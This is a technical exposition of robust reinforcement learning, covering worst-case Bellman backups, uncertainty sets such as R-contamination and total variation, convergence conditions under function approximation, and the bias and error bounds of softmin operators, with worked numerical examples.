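# Softmin and smoothed worst-case objectives in robust reinforcement learning

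## Value functions, uncertainty sets and the worst-case backup

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible over time. The agent often trains in one environment and then works in another. For example, a robot controller may learn in a physics simulator and then run on a real arm whose joints have slightly more friction. To handle this mismatch, robust reinforcement learning replaces the single training environment with a set of plausible ones and looks for behaviour that does well in the least favourable of them.

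The worst-case backup takes a minimum over possible next states or possible environments, which the algorithm must recompute at every learning step. This minimum depends only on the lowest-valued state or environment, and a small change in the values can abruptly change which one that is. Several lines of work therefore replace the minimum with a softmin, a smooth function that can approximate it as closely as the designer wishes.

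### Values, backups and learning from samples

The usual model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, gives a reward t steps ahead the weight γᵗ, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

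The state value of a policy is the expected discounted reward from a state onwards:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

The action value Q^π(s, a) is the same expectation when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. Since the value of a state contains the values of the states that come next, V^π satisfies the Bellman equation:

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′) ]

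A Bellman backup evaluates the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with the current value estimates and stores the result as the new estimate for s. To find the best policy rather than evaluate a given one, the backup takes the maximum over actions instead of the average under π. Grand-Clément (2026) proves in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that repeated sweeps of backups over all states converge to the true values, and that each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

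These sweeps require the transition probabilities. Reinforcement learning, as Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, puts the difference, works from sampled transitions and updates only the state and action at hand. Temporal-difference learning is the basic method of this kind. After the agent moves from s to s′ and receives r, it computes

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

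where α is a small step size and the bracket, the temporal-difference error, measures how far the old estimate lies from one sampled backup. Q-learning does the same for action values, with max_a′ Q(s′, a′) in the place of V(s′).

A table with one entry per state is out of the question when the state is a camera image or a vector of joint angles. Function approximation replaces the table with a parameterised function V_θ(s), either a weighted sum of features θᵀφ(s) or a neural network, and the update moves the parameters:

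θ ← θ + α [ r + γ V_θ(s′) − V_θ(s) ] ∇V_θ(s)

One such step changes the values of many states, including states that the agent has not visited. Rawat notes that the general convergence guarantees hold only for tabular methods. Robustness adds another difficulty, which Wang and Zou (2021) call the "off-transition-kernel" setting in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*. The agent collects samples from one environment but has to learn values for the worst environment in the uncertainty set. This mismatch may cause otherwise stable methods to diverge.

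### The game against nature

Transition probabilities usually come from a finite record of observations or from an imperfect simulator, and the best policy for the estimated model can be a poor one for the real process. Iyengar (2005), in *Robust Dynamic Programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, gave the problem the form that later work adopted, although robust decision processes go back at least to Satia and Lave in 1973. The agent plays a game against an imagined opponent, nature. The agent picks a policy, nature sees it, and nature then picks the transition model that hurts this policy most:

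max_π min_{P ∈ 𝒫} E_{π,P}[ Σ_t γᵗ r(s_t, a_t) ]

The uncertainty set 𝒫 contains the models that nature can choose from. It normally surrounds a nominal model P₀, the one that the designer estimated or that generates the training data. The inner minimum is the worst-case value, or robust value, of the policy.

In every formula here, the agent maximises reward and the adversary minimises it. Wang and Zou, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, instead use costs and an adversary that maximises them. Their results appear below with the sign reversed, so a cost c becomes a reward −c and a maximum over the uncertainty set becomes a minimum.

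In the game as stated, nature chooses a complete model for all states at once. Dynamic programming needs this problem to split into one smaller choice per state, and rectangularity is the assumption that allows the split. An uncertainty set is (s, a)-rectangular if nature may choose the next-state distribution for each state-action pair from its own set 𝒫(s, a), regardless of its choices for the other pairs. It is s-rectangular if nature may choose independently for each state, but the distributions for different actions within a state may be linked. The name comes from Epstein and Schneider's work in economics on decisions with several priors, and refers to a box, in which any permitted first coordinate can be combined with any permitted second one.

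For an (s, a)-rectangular set the robust Bellman backup is

(TV)(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ min_{p ∈ 𝒫(s, a)} Σ_s′ p(s′) V(s′) ]

that is, the reward plus γ times the lowest expected next value that the set permits. To evaluate a fixed policy, one averages the bracket over π(a | s) instead of maximising it. In the s-rectangular case the minimum moves outside the sum over actions, and this changes the shape of the best policy. With (s, a)-rectangular sets the agent loses nothing by always taking one fixed action in each state, as Iyengar's work establishes. With s-rectangular sets it may have to randomise, in the way that a player of rock, paper, scissors does.

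### Why the worst-case backup has one fixed point

The robust backup T is a γ-contraction, which means that it brings any two value estimates closer together by at least the factor γ. The proof is short. Take two estimates U and V, and let d be the largest difference between them at any state. Under any single distribution p the expected value of U exceeds that of V by at most d, because the weights in p sum to one. Minimising both expectations over the same set preserves the inequality, and so does adding the same reward and then maximising over the same actions. The factor γ in front of the minimum turns d into γd. Exchanging U and V gives the other direction, hence

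max_s | (TU)(s) − (TV)(s) | ≤ γ max_s | U(s) − V(s) |

Two different fixed points cannot exist, since the distance d between them would have to satisfy d ≤ γd. Repeated backups also converge from any starting estimate, and after k sweeps the error is at most γᵏ times the initial one. At γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps are enough to cut the error by a factor of a hundred. The adversary does not increase the number of sweeps, but it adds computation to each one, and according to *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023), evaluating the minimum can be prohibitive in practice. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2020) proves the contraction for both kinds of rectangular set. It also proves monotonicity, which means that raising the estimated values never lowers the result of a backup.

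The proof did not use rectangularity, and Grand-Clément derives the contraction for any compact uncertainty set. Rectangularity ensures that the fixed point is the policy's true worst-case value. In one of his examples without it, a single unknown number p between 0 and 1 governs the transitions out of two states, A and B, and γ is 0, so only the next reward matters. One policy earns 1 − p on average from A and 2p − 1 from B. The backup minimizes over p separately at each state, which gives a value of 0 at A (p = 1) and −1 at B (p = 0). For an agent that starts in A or B with equal probability, these values imply a worst-case average reward of −0.5. But p is the same in both states, so the average reward is p/2, and its minimum is 0. The fixed point understates what the policy guarantees because the backup lets p differ between the states.

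This also explains a statement in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) that contractive robust Bellman operators do not exist for non-rectangular sets. The statement conflicts with Grand-Clément's proposition if read literally, but it is reasonable if it refers to an operator whose fixed point is the true worst-case value. Finding that value without rectangularity is hard even for a fixed policy. Grand-Clément shows that the general case is NP-hard by reducing to it the problem of finding a route that visits every node of a network exactly once. Most papers use a rectangular adversary, despite the extra pessimism, because it keeps the recursion exact.

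### The common uncertainty sets

Four families of uncertainty sets recur. In each, p₀ is the nominal distribution P₀(· | s, a), and the radius R or ρ limits how far the adversary can depart from it.

- R-contamination: all mixtures (1 − R) p₀ + R q, where q is any distribution over the states and 0 ≤ R ≤ 1.
- Total variation: all p with ½ Σ_s′ |p(s′) − p₀(s′)| ≤ ρ, so that at most a share ρ of the probability changes place.
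- Kullback-Leibler: all p with Σ_s′ p(s′) log( p(s′)/p₀(s′) ) ≤ ρ.
- Wasserstein: all p that one can reach from p₀ by moving probability between states at a total cost of at most ρ, where the cost of a move is the amount moved times the distance between the two states.

Uncertainty sets differ in what they let the adversary do with states that the nominal model p₀ never reaches. A set that bounds the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(p‖p₀) rules these states out, because the divergence is infinite if p gives any probability to a state where p₀ gives none. Contamination and total variation sets allow them, however distant they are. A Wasserstein set also allows them, but the adversary can move less probability to a state the farther away it is. This suits physical systems, where a disturbance shifts a robot arm by a centimetre more easily than by a metre.

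In his 2002 technical report, the early version of his paper, Iyengar sets the Kullback-Leibler radius so that the uncertainty set contains the true distribution with a chosen probability. With n observations of a state-action pair and |S| possible next states, the radius is approximately the corresponding quantile of a chi-squared distribution with |S| − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by 2n. For three next states, 100 observations and 95 per cent confidence, the radius is about 0.03. Wang and Zou do not derive the R in R-contamination from data. They treat it as a design parameter and take the model from robust statistics, where Huber used it for samples in which a small fraction of the observations may be arbitrary.

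### The R-contamination backup in closed form

The appeal of the R-contamination set lies in its arithmetic. Under the mixture (1 − R) p₀ + R q, the expected next value is (1 − R) times the nominal expectation plus R times the expectation under q. The adversary controls only q. A weighted average cannot fall below its smallest entry, and it reaches that entry when q puts all its weight on the state with the lowest value. Therefore

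min_{p ∈ 𝒫(s, a)} Σ_s′ p(s′) V(s′) = (1 − R) Σ_s′ p₀(s′) V(s′) + R min_x V(x)

where x runs over all states. Suppose there are three states with current values 10, 6 and 1, and that the action under consideration has the reward 1 and the nominal next-state probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With γ = 0.9 and R = 0.2, the nominal expectation is 6 + 1.8 + 0.1 = 7.9. The worst-case expectation is 0.8 × 7.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.52, and the backup gives 1 + 0.9 × 6.52 = 6.868. The table sets this beside the ordinary backup and the one for a total variation set of the same radius, in which the adversary moves 0.2 of the probability from the best state to the worst.

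| | State 1 (V = 10) | State 2 (V = 6) | State 3 (V = 1) | Expected next value | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 7.90 | 8.110 |
| R-contamination, R = 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 6.52 | 6.868 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 6.10 | 6.490 |

Total variation gives the lower figure because, as Wang and Zou observe, every R-contamination set lies inside the total variation ball of radius R, and the minimum over a larger set cannot be higher. The total variation set is therefore the more conservative of the two, although Wang and Zou conclude the opposite from the same inclusion. Contamination can also be too pessimistic, since with probability R the adversary moves the agent to the worst state anywhere in the model, even if no physical process could take it there. If the nominal probabilities were 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so that the action could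 never lead to the third state, the formula would still give 0.8 × 8.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.92, against a nominal 8.4.

The closed form also turns easily into a learning rule. The nominal distribution enters only through an expectation, so a single observed next state s′ gives an unbiased estimate of that part. In rewards, Wang and Zou's robust Q-learning is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ (1 − R) V(s′) + γ R min_x V(x) ]

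with V(x) = max_b Q(x, b). It needs no model of the transitions and no more memory than ordinary Q-learning. They prove that on a table it converges to the optimal robust values with probability one, provided that the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and that it needs as many samples as ordinary Q-learning up to a constant factor. The remaining obstacle is the term min_x V(x), which ranges over the entire state space. It is one of the places where a softmin comes in.

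### Environments that share a context

Many robust learning problems start from a simulator with adjustable settings, and nobody writes down a separate set of distributions for each state. Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*, describe such problems with a contextual Markov decision process. A context c, for instance the mass of a robot or the size of a part it has to handle, selects one environment from a family. All members of the family share their states and actions, while the transition probabilities P_c and the rewards r_c depend on c. The designer specifies a set C of plausible contexts, and the robust objective is

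max_π min_{c ∈ C} E_{π,c}[ Σ_t γᵗ r_c(s_t, a_t) ]

In this objective, the adversary chooses a context before the episode begins, and that context stays fixed throughout. For a given policy π, each context c has an ordinary value function V_c^π with its own Bellman equation. The worst case is the smallest of these values at the starting state s, min_c V_c^π(s).

A different problem results if the minimum over contexts goes inside the backup:

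V(s) = min_{c ∈ C} Σ_a π(a | s) [ r_c(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P_c(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here the adversary may pick a new context at every step, for example making the robot heavy on a slope and light in a gust of wind. The resulting value is never higher than when the context is fixed, because the adversary can also keep c constant. The right version depends on the application. A robot's mass does not change within an episode unless it picks something up, whereas wind and road surface do.

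The distinction matters much less for rectangular sets. Iyengar's report proves that a stationary policy, one that depends only on the current state, has the same worst-case value whether nature must keep its choice for each state-action pair or may revise it on every visit. Because the policy behaves the same way each time, nature's best reply also stays the same. Nilim and El Ghaoui add in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a short conference version of their work, that over a finite horizon the gap between the two adversaries' worst-case values shrinks geometrically as the horizon grows. These results do not cover a context such as mass, because it governs the transitions out of every state together, like p in the example with A and B, and the set of models it generates is generally not rectangular.

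If the context is fixed, the agent can also learn about it during the episode. In the peg-insertion task that Xie and colleagues use, a robot can gauge the strength of its own motors after a few movements, although it cannot tell the size of the peg without trying it in a box. Another of Grand-Clément's examples shows how much such learning can help. From a starting state, one of two actions leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, after which the agent returns to the start. A hidden context with two possible values determines which action leads to the good state. The best worst-case policy without memory chooses by coin toss each time, which at γ = 0.9 is worth about 2.37. A policy that tosses a coin once, observes which state follows and then always takes the action that leads to the good state is worth about 4.29 in either context. If the adversary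 may redraw the context on every return to the start, the agent learns nothing about the next result from the first, and no policy can guarantee more than about 2.37. The advantage also disappears with a fixed context if the set includes one in which both actions lead to the good state half the time, because neither action is better in that context.

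## Why the exact worst-case backup is hard to scale

The exact minimum in the worst-case backup is practical to compute when the adversary has few options or when a formula gives the best one. Most large problems meet neither condition. A softmin can remove only the difficulties that arise because the minimum is not smooth.

### Small hypothesis sets

An agent with only a few hypotheses about its environment can compute a policy's value under each one and take the lowest. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) builds such an agent. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decisions for agents that can assign probabilities to only part of their uncertainty. The agent averages over that part and takes the worst case over the rest, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Its beliefs are a finite list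 of entries, each with a probability distribution μ over histories, a weight λ, and an offset b that preserves the value of histories that observations have ruled out. For a policy with return f, each entry gives the number λE_μ[f] + b, and the policy's value is the lowest of these numbers. Observations change the entries but never add new ones, because the update is linear, so the minimum stays easy to compute.

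The main test was a two-armed bandit, a stateless problem in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent must learn which is which. In a risky world, each pull of the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is better and takes the worst case over safe and risky worlds. The Bayesian agent starts with a prior probability that the world is risky and greedily picks the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret is how much less expected reward an agent gets than the best policy for the true world.

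| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 609.6 | 960.0 |
| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 0.01 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

If the large loss has a probability of 1 per cent, each pull of the trapped arm loses 9.6 in expected reward. The infra-Bayesian agent pulled that arm once in the median run, and the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior pulled it more than 60 times. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm loses 0.4, so the infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 39.6 means that it pulled the worse arm 99 times, avoiding the better arm almost throughout in case it was a trap.

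Worst-case evaluation therefore protected the agent against a badly wrong prior, but made it perform considerably worse when the world was safe. It did no better than a Bayesian agent with the right prior. Aryal and colleagues restrict their implementation to stateless problems with finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses, and leave large hypothesis classes and function approximation as open problems.

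### Worst models in closed form

A much larger uncertainty set is affordable if its worst model has a closed form, as the R-contamination set does. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* derives such forms for norm balls, in which the vector of deviations from the nominal probabilities has a limited length b. In the (s, a)-rectangular case,

min_p Σ_s′ p(s′) V(s′) = Σ_s′ p₀(s′) V(s′) − b κ(V)

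where κ(V) measures how far the values are from being all equal. If length means the sum of absolute deviations (the ℓ1 norm), κ(V) is half the difference between the highest and the lowest value. If it means Euclidean length (the ℓ2 norm), κ(V) is the square root of the summed squared deviations from the mean. The total variation set with ρ = 0.2 from the earlier example is an ℓ1 ball with b = 0.4. With values of 10, 6 and 1, the formula subtracts 0.4 × 4.5 = 1.8 from the nominal 7.9, which gives the 6.1 in the table there.

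At every state-action pair, the worst model's transition probabilities equal the nominal ones minus a multiple of the same vector. Because the vector is shared, how often the worst model visits each state can be computed from nominal visit frequencies alone, which makes it possible to compute the gradient of the robust value with respect to the policy. On randomly generated problems with 10 to 500 states and ℓ1 balls, an update computed this way took 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as a non-robust one. Finding the worst model with a linear-programming solver instead took 326 times as long as the non-robust update at 10 states and 10 actions, and 925 times as long at 500 states and 50 actions. With s-rectangular sets, it took 5,343 times as long on the largest problem. The solver figures come from only a few runs, but the gap is too large for that to matter.

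The formula is fast because it ignores the requirement that probabilities cannot be negative. Suppose the nominal probabilities of the three states are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, with an expected value of 3.4. The formula subtracts 0.2 from the best state's probability of 0.1, which makes it -0.1, and returns 1.6. An adversary limited to valid probabilities can take 0.1 from each of the two better states, which leaves an expected value of 2.0. The closed form is therefore more pessimistic than the uncertainty set warrants. The paper also leaves open whether its gradient extends to Kullback-Leibler sets and similar sets.

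### A minimisation for every state and action

Without a closed form, the backup at each state-action pair is an optimisation problem with one variable per possible next state. A model with 10,000 states and 10 actions requires 100,000 of these problems in every sweep. Duality, the standard technique of replacing an optimisation problem by an equivalent one over other variables, can reduce each to a search over a single number. For a total variation set,

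min_p Σ_s′ p(s′) V(s′) = max_a { Σ_s′ p₀(s′) min(V(s′), a) − ρ [ a − min_x V(x) ] }

where the cap a runs from the lowest value to the highest. In the last example, the best cap is 6. The capped values are 6, 6 and 1, their nominal expectation is 3.0, and subtracting 0.2 × 5 gives the correct 2.0. The search has become easy, but the lowest value over all states is still part of the formula.

When values are stored in a table, a program can keep track of this lowest value because each learning step changes only one entry. With function approximation, one parameter update may change the value of every state, so the program has to search for the lowest value again. If the values come from a neural network over continuous states, each search is a non-convex optimisation problem.

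Additional structure can reduce the number of minimisations. Liu and Xu (2024), in *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, assume that every next-state distribution is a mixture of d unknown distributions, weighted by known features φ₁(s, a), …, φ_d(s, a). The adversary perturbs the d component distributions, so d minimisations per time step cover all state-action pairs. Each minimisation still involves the lowest value of any next state.

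*Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (Roy, Xu and Pokutta, 2017) uses the same ellipsoid of deviations for all state-action pairs. With d linear features, the minimum over this ellipsoid depends on the parameters only through a d × d matrix, which the program computes once. Each update then takes only on the order of d² operations if a low-rank matrix approximates the ellipsoid well. Otherwise, the number of operations grows with the number of states.

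A softmin over the state space does not shorten this step, because it replaces the lowest value with a sum of exponentials that has one term for each state.

### Learning around an unknown nominal model

The formulas so far contain the nominal probabilities p₀, which a learning agent usually does not know. It sees only one next state at a time. Roy and colleagues therefore write every model in the uncertainty set as p₀ + x, where the deviation x comes from a known set U. In rewards instead of their costs, their robust Q-learning is

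Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ V(s′) + γ min_{x ∈ U} Σ_y x(y) V(y) ]

The observed next state s′ supplies the nominal part and U supplies the adversary's part. However, p₀ + x must be a probability distribution, and without p₀ the agent cannot tell which deviations would make an entry negative. The algorithm keeps them all. Let δ be the largest ℓ1 distance from a deviation in this enlarged set to the nearest admissible one. Roy and colleagues prove convergence if γ(1 + δ) < 1, with an error of at most

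γδ / (1 − γ(1 + δ))

as a fraction of the largest true action value. At γ = 0.9, δ has to stay below 0.111, and at γ = 0.99 below about 0.01. Even within the permitted range the guarantee is often weak. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05 it allows an error of 82 per cent.

The gap δ is zero only if every nominal probability is large compared with the permitted deviations. For nominal probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and a total variation radius of 0.2, δ is 0.2, which is too large for γ = 0.9. In large problems most actions lead to only a few states, so most entries of p₀ are zero and any ball around p₀ contains inadmissible models. Wang and Zou need no condition on the discount factor, because the R-contamination backup is linear in p₀ and they do not have to enlarge the set.

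An unknown nominal model is also a problem for the closed-form policy gradient, which requires the visit frequencies for a "starting distribution" with negative as well as positive entries. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* leaves it unclear how to estimate these frequencies without bias from sampled trajectories.

### Why a sampled minimum is too high

If the agent cannot search all states, it can take the minimum over those it has observed. This estimate is never below the true minimum and is often above it, because the bad states may be rare. A state with probability p is absent from n independent samples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In the running example, the three states have values 10, 6 and 1 and nominal probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Ten samples miss the worst state with a probability of 35 per cent, and the average sampled minimum is 2.77 instead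 of 1. The average is 4.26 with five samples and 1.03 with fifty. If the worst state had a probability of only 0.001, the agent would need about 3,000 samples to see it with 95 per cent probability.

The error compounds over repeated backups. If the minimum estimated from ten samples is too high by 1.77 on average, an R-contamination backup with R = 0.2 and γ = 0.9 is too high by 0.9 × 0.2 × 1.77 = 0.32 on average. If this excess is the same in every state, the fixed point is too high by 0.32/(1 − 0.9) = 3.2.

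A similar bias arises when the agent builds an uncertainty set around observed frequencies. In the dual formula for total variation, the expression in braces is linear in p₀ for each cap a, so its maximum over a is a convex function of p₀. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function over random inputs is at least its value at the average input. The observed frequencies equal p₀ on average, so the estimated worst case is on average at least as high as the true one, even if the agent knows the lowest value over all states. The R-contamination formula is linear and does not have this part of the bias. A Kullback-Leibler set around the observed frequencies is particularly prone to overestimating the worst case, since it gives no probability to a state that the agent has not seen.

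Errors in the learned values bias the minimum in the opposite direction, because a minimum over many noisy values tends to select one whose error is negative. The two effects need not cancel, since one depends on which states the agent has visited and the other on how accurately it has learned their values.

Smoothing the minimum does not solve the coverage problem, because a softmin over sampled states has no term for a state missing from the sample. Accounting for missing states requires more data, a simulator that can start in rare states, or an assumption about unseen states.

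### Uncertainty that links the states

All of these calculations rely on rectangularity. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved that without it, finding the optimal robust policy is strongly NP-hard. The problem is tractable for convex s-rectangular sets. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) found that, without assumptions on the rewards, s-rectangular and (s, a)-rectangular sets are the only tractable ones.

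The hardness matters in practice when one fixed parameter, such as a robot's mass, governs many transitions, because the resulting uncertainty set is generally not rectangular. With a finite list of masses, evaluating a given policy is still easy, but finding the best policy is harder. A softmin over the masses makes the objective smoother but does not uncouple the states. A sufficiently sharp softmin approximates the hard minimum arbitrarily closely, so it cannot make the general problem easy.

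### How function approximation can make learning diverge

With function approximation, the mismatch between the nominal model and the worst-case one can destroy the contraction. Consider two states and no rewards, so that the true worst-case value is 0 everywhere. A single parameter θ represents the values, with V(1) = θ and V(2) = 2θ. Under the nominal model the agent stays in state 1 for ever, and the uncertainty set is the R-contamination set. If θ is negative, state 2 has the lowest value, and the robust target in state 1 is

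γ [ (1 − R) θ + R · 2θ ] = γ (1 + R) θ

With γ = 0.95 and R = 0.2, the target is 1.14θ. Each update moves θ towards a number farther from zero than θ, so θ falls without limit. Ordinary temporal-difference learning on the same data has the target 0.95θ and converges to the correct value. If the agent occasionally restarts in state 2, from which the nominal model leads back to state 1, updates at state 2 pull θ back towards zero. They prevent divergence only if they make up more than about 7.5 per cent of all updates. A softmin would not prevent divergence, because for a strongly negative θ the softmin of θ and 2θ is close to 2θ.

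Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*, gave a condition that rules out such behaviour for linear features. Their algorithm applies the robust backup to the current approximation and then picks the weights that fit the result best. The fit gives more weight to states that the data visit often. Measured with these weights, the fitting step never increases the distance between two value estimates, but the robust backup may increase it, because the adversary can send the agent to states that the data rarely visit. The condition limits how far it can do so. For some κ < 1, every model P in the uncertainty set must satisfy

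γ P(s′ | s, π(s)) ≤ κ P̂(s′ | s, π(s))

for all states s and s′, where P̂ is the model that generates the data. The backup then contracts by the factor κ in the weighted distance, and the approximation error of the fixed point is of the order 1/(1 − κ).

At γ = 0.9, the adversary may therefore raise the probability of a next state by less than 11 per cent of its value under P̂, and at γ = 0.99 by about 1 per cent. It cannot use any transition that is impossible under P̂. This is prohibitive for an R-contamination set. With 100 states, even in the most favourable case, where the data-generating nominal model moves to each state with the same probability, R has to stay below about 0.0011 at γ = 0.9. Tamar and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may appear quite restrictive as γ approaches 1, and they show that the iteration may diverge if the condition fails at just one state.

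They also point out two exceptions. Transitions to a terminal state need not satisfy the inequality, since nothing follows a terminal state, so the method can be used for optimal stopping problems such as deciding when to exercise a financial option. The condition is also unnecessary for approximators that compute each state's value as an average of other values. These approximators cannot extrapolate as 2θ does in the example, and they preserve the contraction in the largest error.

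Roy and colleagues adopt the inequality for linear features. Because they also enlarge the uncertainty set, they need κ² + γ²δ² < ½, where δ is now a weighted version of the gap. Summing the inequality over all next states shows that κ cannot be smaller than γ, so the discount factor γ must be below 0.71 whenever the gap is not zero. At 0.71, a reward ten steps ahead has only about 3 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, so the horizon is too short for most control tasks.

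These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for convergence, so a method may work well outside them. Wang and Zou nevertheless report signs of instability in practice. They tested the non-robust version of TDC, a temporal-difference method that corrects for data from another policy, on Frozen Lake, a 4 × 4 grid world. They found that it could diverge as the mismatch between training and test models grew. However, they measured divergence by the gradient of a robust objective that non-robust TDC does not minimise, so the test does not clearly distinguish unstable learning from learning a different value.

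### A minimiser that jumps

Gradient methods avoid the discount-factor conditions. They adjust θ to reduce the squared distance between V_θ and the projection of its robust backup onto the functions that the features can represent. Roy et al. and Wang and Zou both use this approach. The hard minimum causes a separate problem for these methods because they need its derivative with respect to θ.

If a single state x* has the lowest value, the gradient of min_x V_θ(x) is ∇V_θ(x*), and no other state contributes. Suppose V_θ is linear in the features, state A has features (1, 0), state B has features (0, 1), and θ = (1.00, 1.01). A has the lowest value, so the gradient is (1, 0). If an update raises the first parameter by 0.02, B becomes the lowest state and the gradient becomes (0, 1), although the minimum has only risen from 1.00 to 1.01. When A and B tie exactly, the minimum has no gradient.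 Standard convergence proofs for gradient descent assume that a small step changes the gradient only slightly, which is not true here.

The shape of the uncertainty set determines how often these jumps occur. For an ℓ1 ball, the derivative of κ(V) is ½ for the state with the highest value, −½ for the state with the lowest and 0 for the rest, so it jumps whenever a different state becomes the highest or lowest. For an ℓ2 ball, the derivative with respect to each state's value is that value's deviation from the mean divided by κ(V), which varies smoothly unless all values are equal. A round uncertainty set therefore provides some smoothing without a softmin. Roy and colleagues rely on this to define their gradient, assuming a ball or an ellipsoid on which small changes in θ cause no jumps.

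The R-contamination set has a corner for every state, and its worst case jumps from one corner to another as the values change, so Wang and Zou replace the hard minimum with a softmin. The derivative of the softmin is a weighted average of the gradients at all states, with the largest weights on the states with the lowest values. When A and B have nearly equal values, their feature vectors receive similar weights at moderate sharpness, and the weights shift gradually as one value overtakes the other.

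## Softmin operators and the error each one introduces

A softmin turns a list of values v₁, …, v_n into one number near the lowest of them. Three softmin operators are common in reinforcement learning, and all use the exponentials exp(−βv_i), which are largest for the lowest values. They differ in whether the result lies above or below the true minimum, and in whether repeated backups still converge to a single answer. Most published results are about the corresponding smooth maxima. Because the minimum of a list is minus the maximum of the negated list, those results hold here with the signs reversed.

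### Three operators

The summed softmin is

S_β(v) = −(1/β) log Σ_i exp(−βv_i)

Wang and Zou put it in the place of min_x V(x) in the R-contamination backup. The averaged softmin gives each value a positive weight w_i, and the weights sum to one:

A_β(v) = −(1/β) log Σ_i w_i exp(−βv_i)

With equal weights this is the minimising form of mellowmax, which Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed as a replacement for the more common Boltzmann average:

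B_β(v) = Σ_i v_i exp(−βv_i) / Σ_j exp(−βv_j)

The table applies the three operators to the values 10, 8 and 2 with equal weights.

| Operator | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed softmin | −4.92 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Averaged softmin | 6.06 | 3.10 | 2.11 |
| Boltzmann average | 5.45 | 2.02 | 2.00 |

At β = 0.1, the summed softmin is below every value. The other two operators always lie between the lowest value and the mean, which is 6.67 here. With equal weights, the summed form is lower than the averaged form by exactly log(n)/β, which is 10.99 for three values at β = 0.1.

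The effect of the sharpness β depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all values by ten has the same effect on the relative error as multiplying β by ten, so β = 1 is sharp for values in the hundreds and very soft for values below 0.1.

### The distance from the minimum

Let m be the lowest value. The sum Σ exp(−βv_i) contains the term exp(−βm), and none of its n terms is larger. It therefore lies between exp(−βm) and n exp(−βm), and taking logarithms gives

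m − log(n)/β ≤ S_β(v) ≤ m

as Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, show for the maximum. For the averaged softmin, let p be the weight of the lowest value, or the combined weight if several values tie for it. The average of the exponentials lies between p exp(−βm) and exp(−βm), so

m ≤ A_β(v) ≤ m + log(1/p)/β

The summed softmin is thus pessimistic and the averaged softmin optimistic. This matters to a designer who wants a guarantee, because only the summed softmin is a valid lower bound on the true minimum.

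The two errors also peak in opposite situations. The summed softmin's error reaches its maximum of log(n)/β when all values are equal, so the adversary's choice of state makes no difference. The averaged softmin is exact in that case, and its error approaches the same maximum when one value lies far below the rest, which is when the adversary can do the most damage. In the example at β = 1, the lowest value is 6 below the next one, and the averaged softmin is too high by 1.096, close to the maximum of log 3 ≈ 1.099.

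The Boltzmann average equals the summed softmin plus H/β, where H is the entropy of the Boltzmann weights. Entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread and lies between 0 and log n. The Boltzmann average is therefore at most log(n)/β above the minimum, a bound that Pan, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates*, also use. With equal weights in the averaged form, the order is always

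S_β(v) ≤ m ≤ B_β(v) ≤ A_β(v)

Because of this order, the summed softmin adds to the downward bias of a minimum over noisy values, and the Boltzmann average reduces it. Pan and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the overestimation of a maximum.

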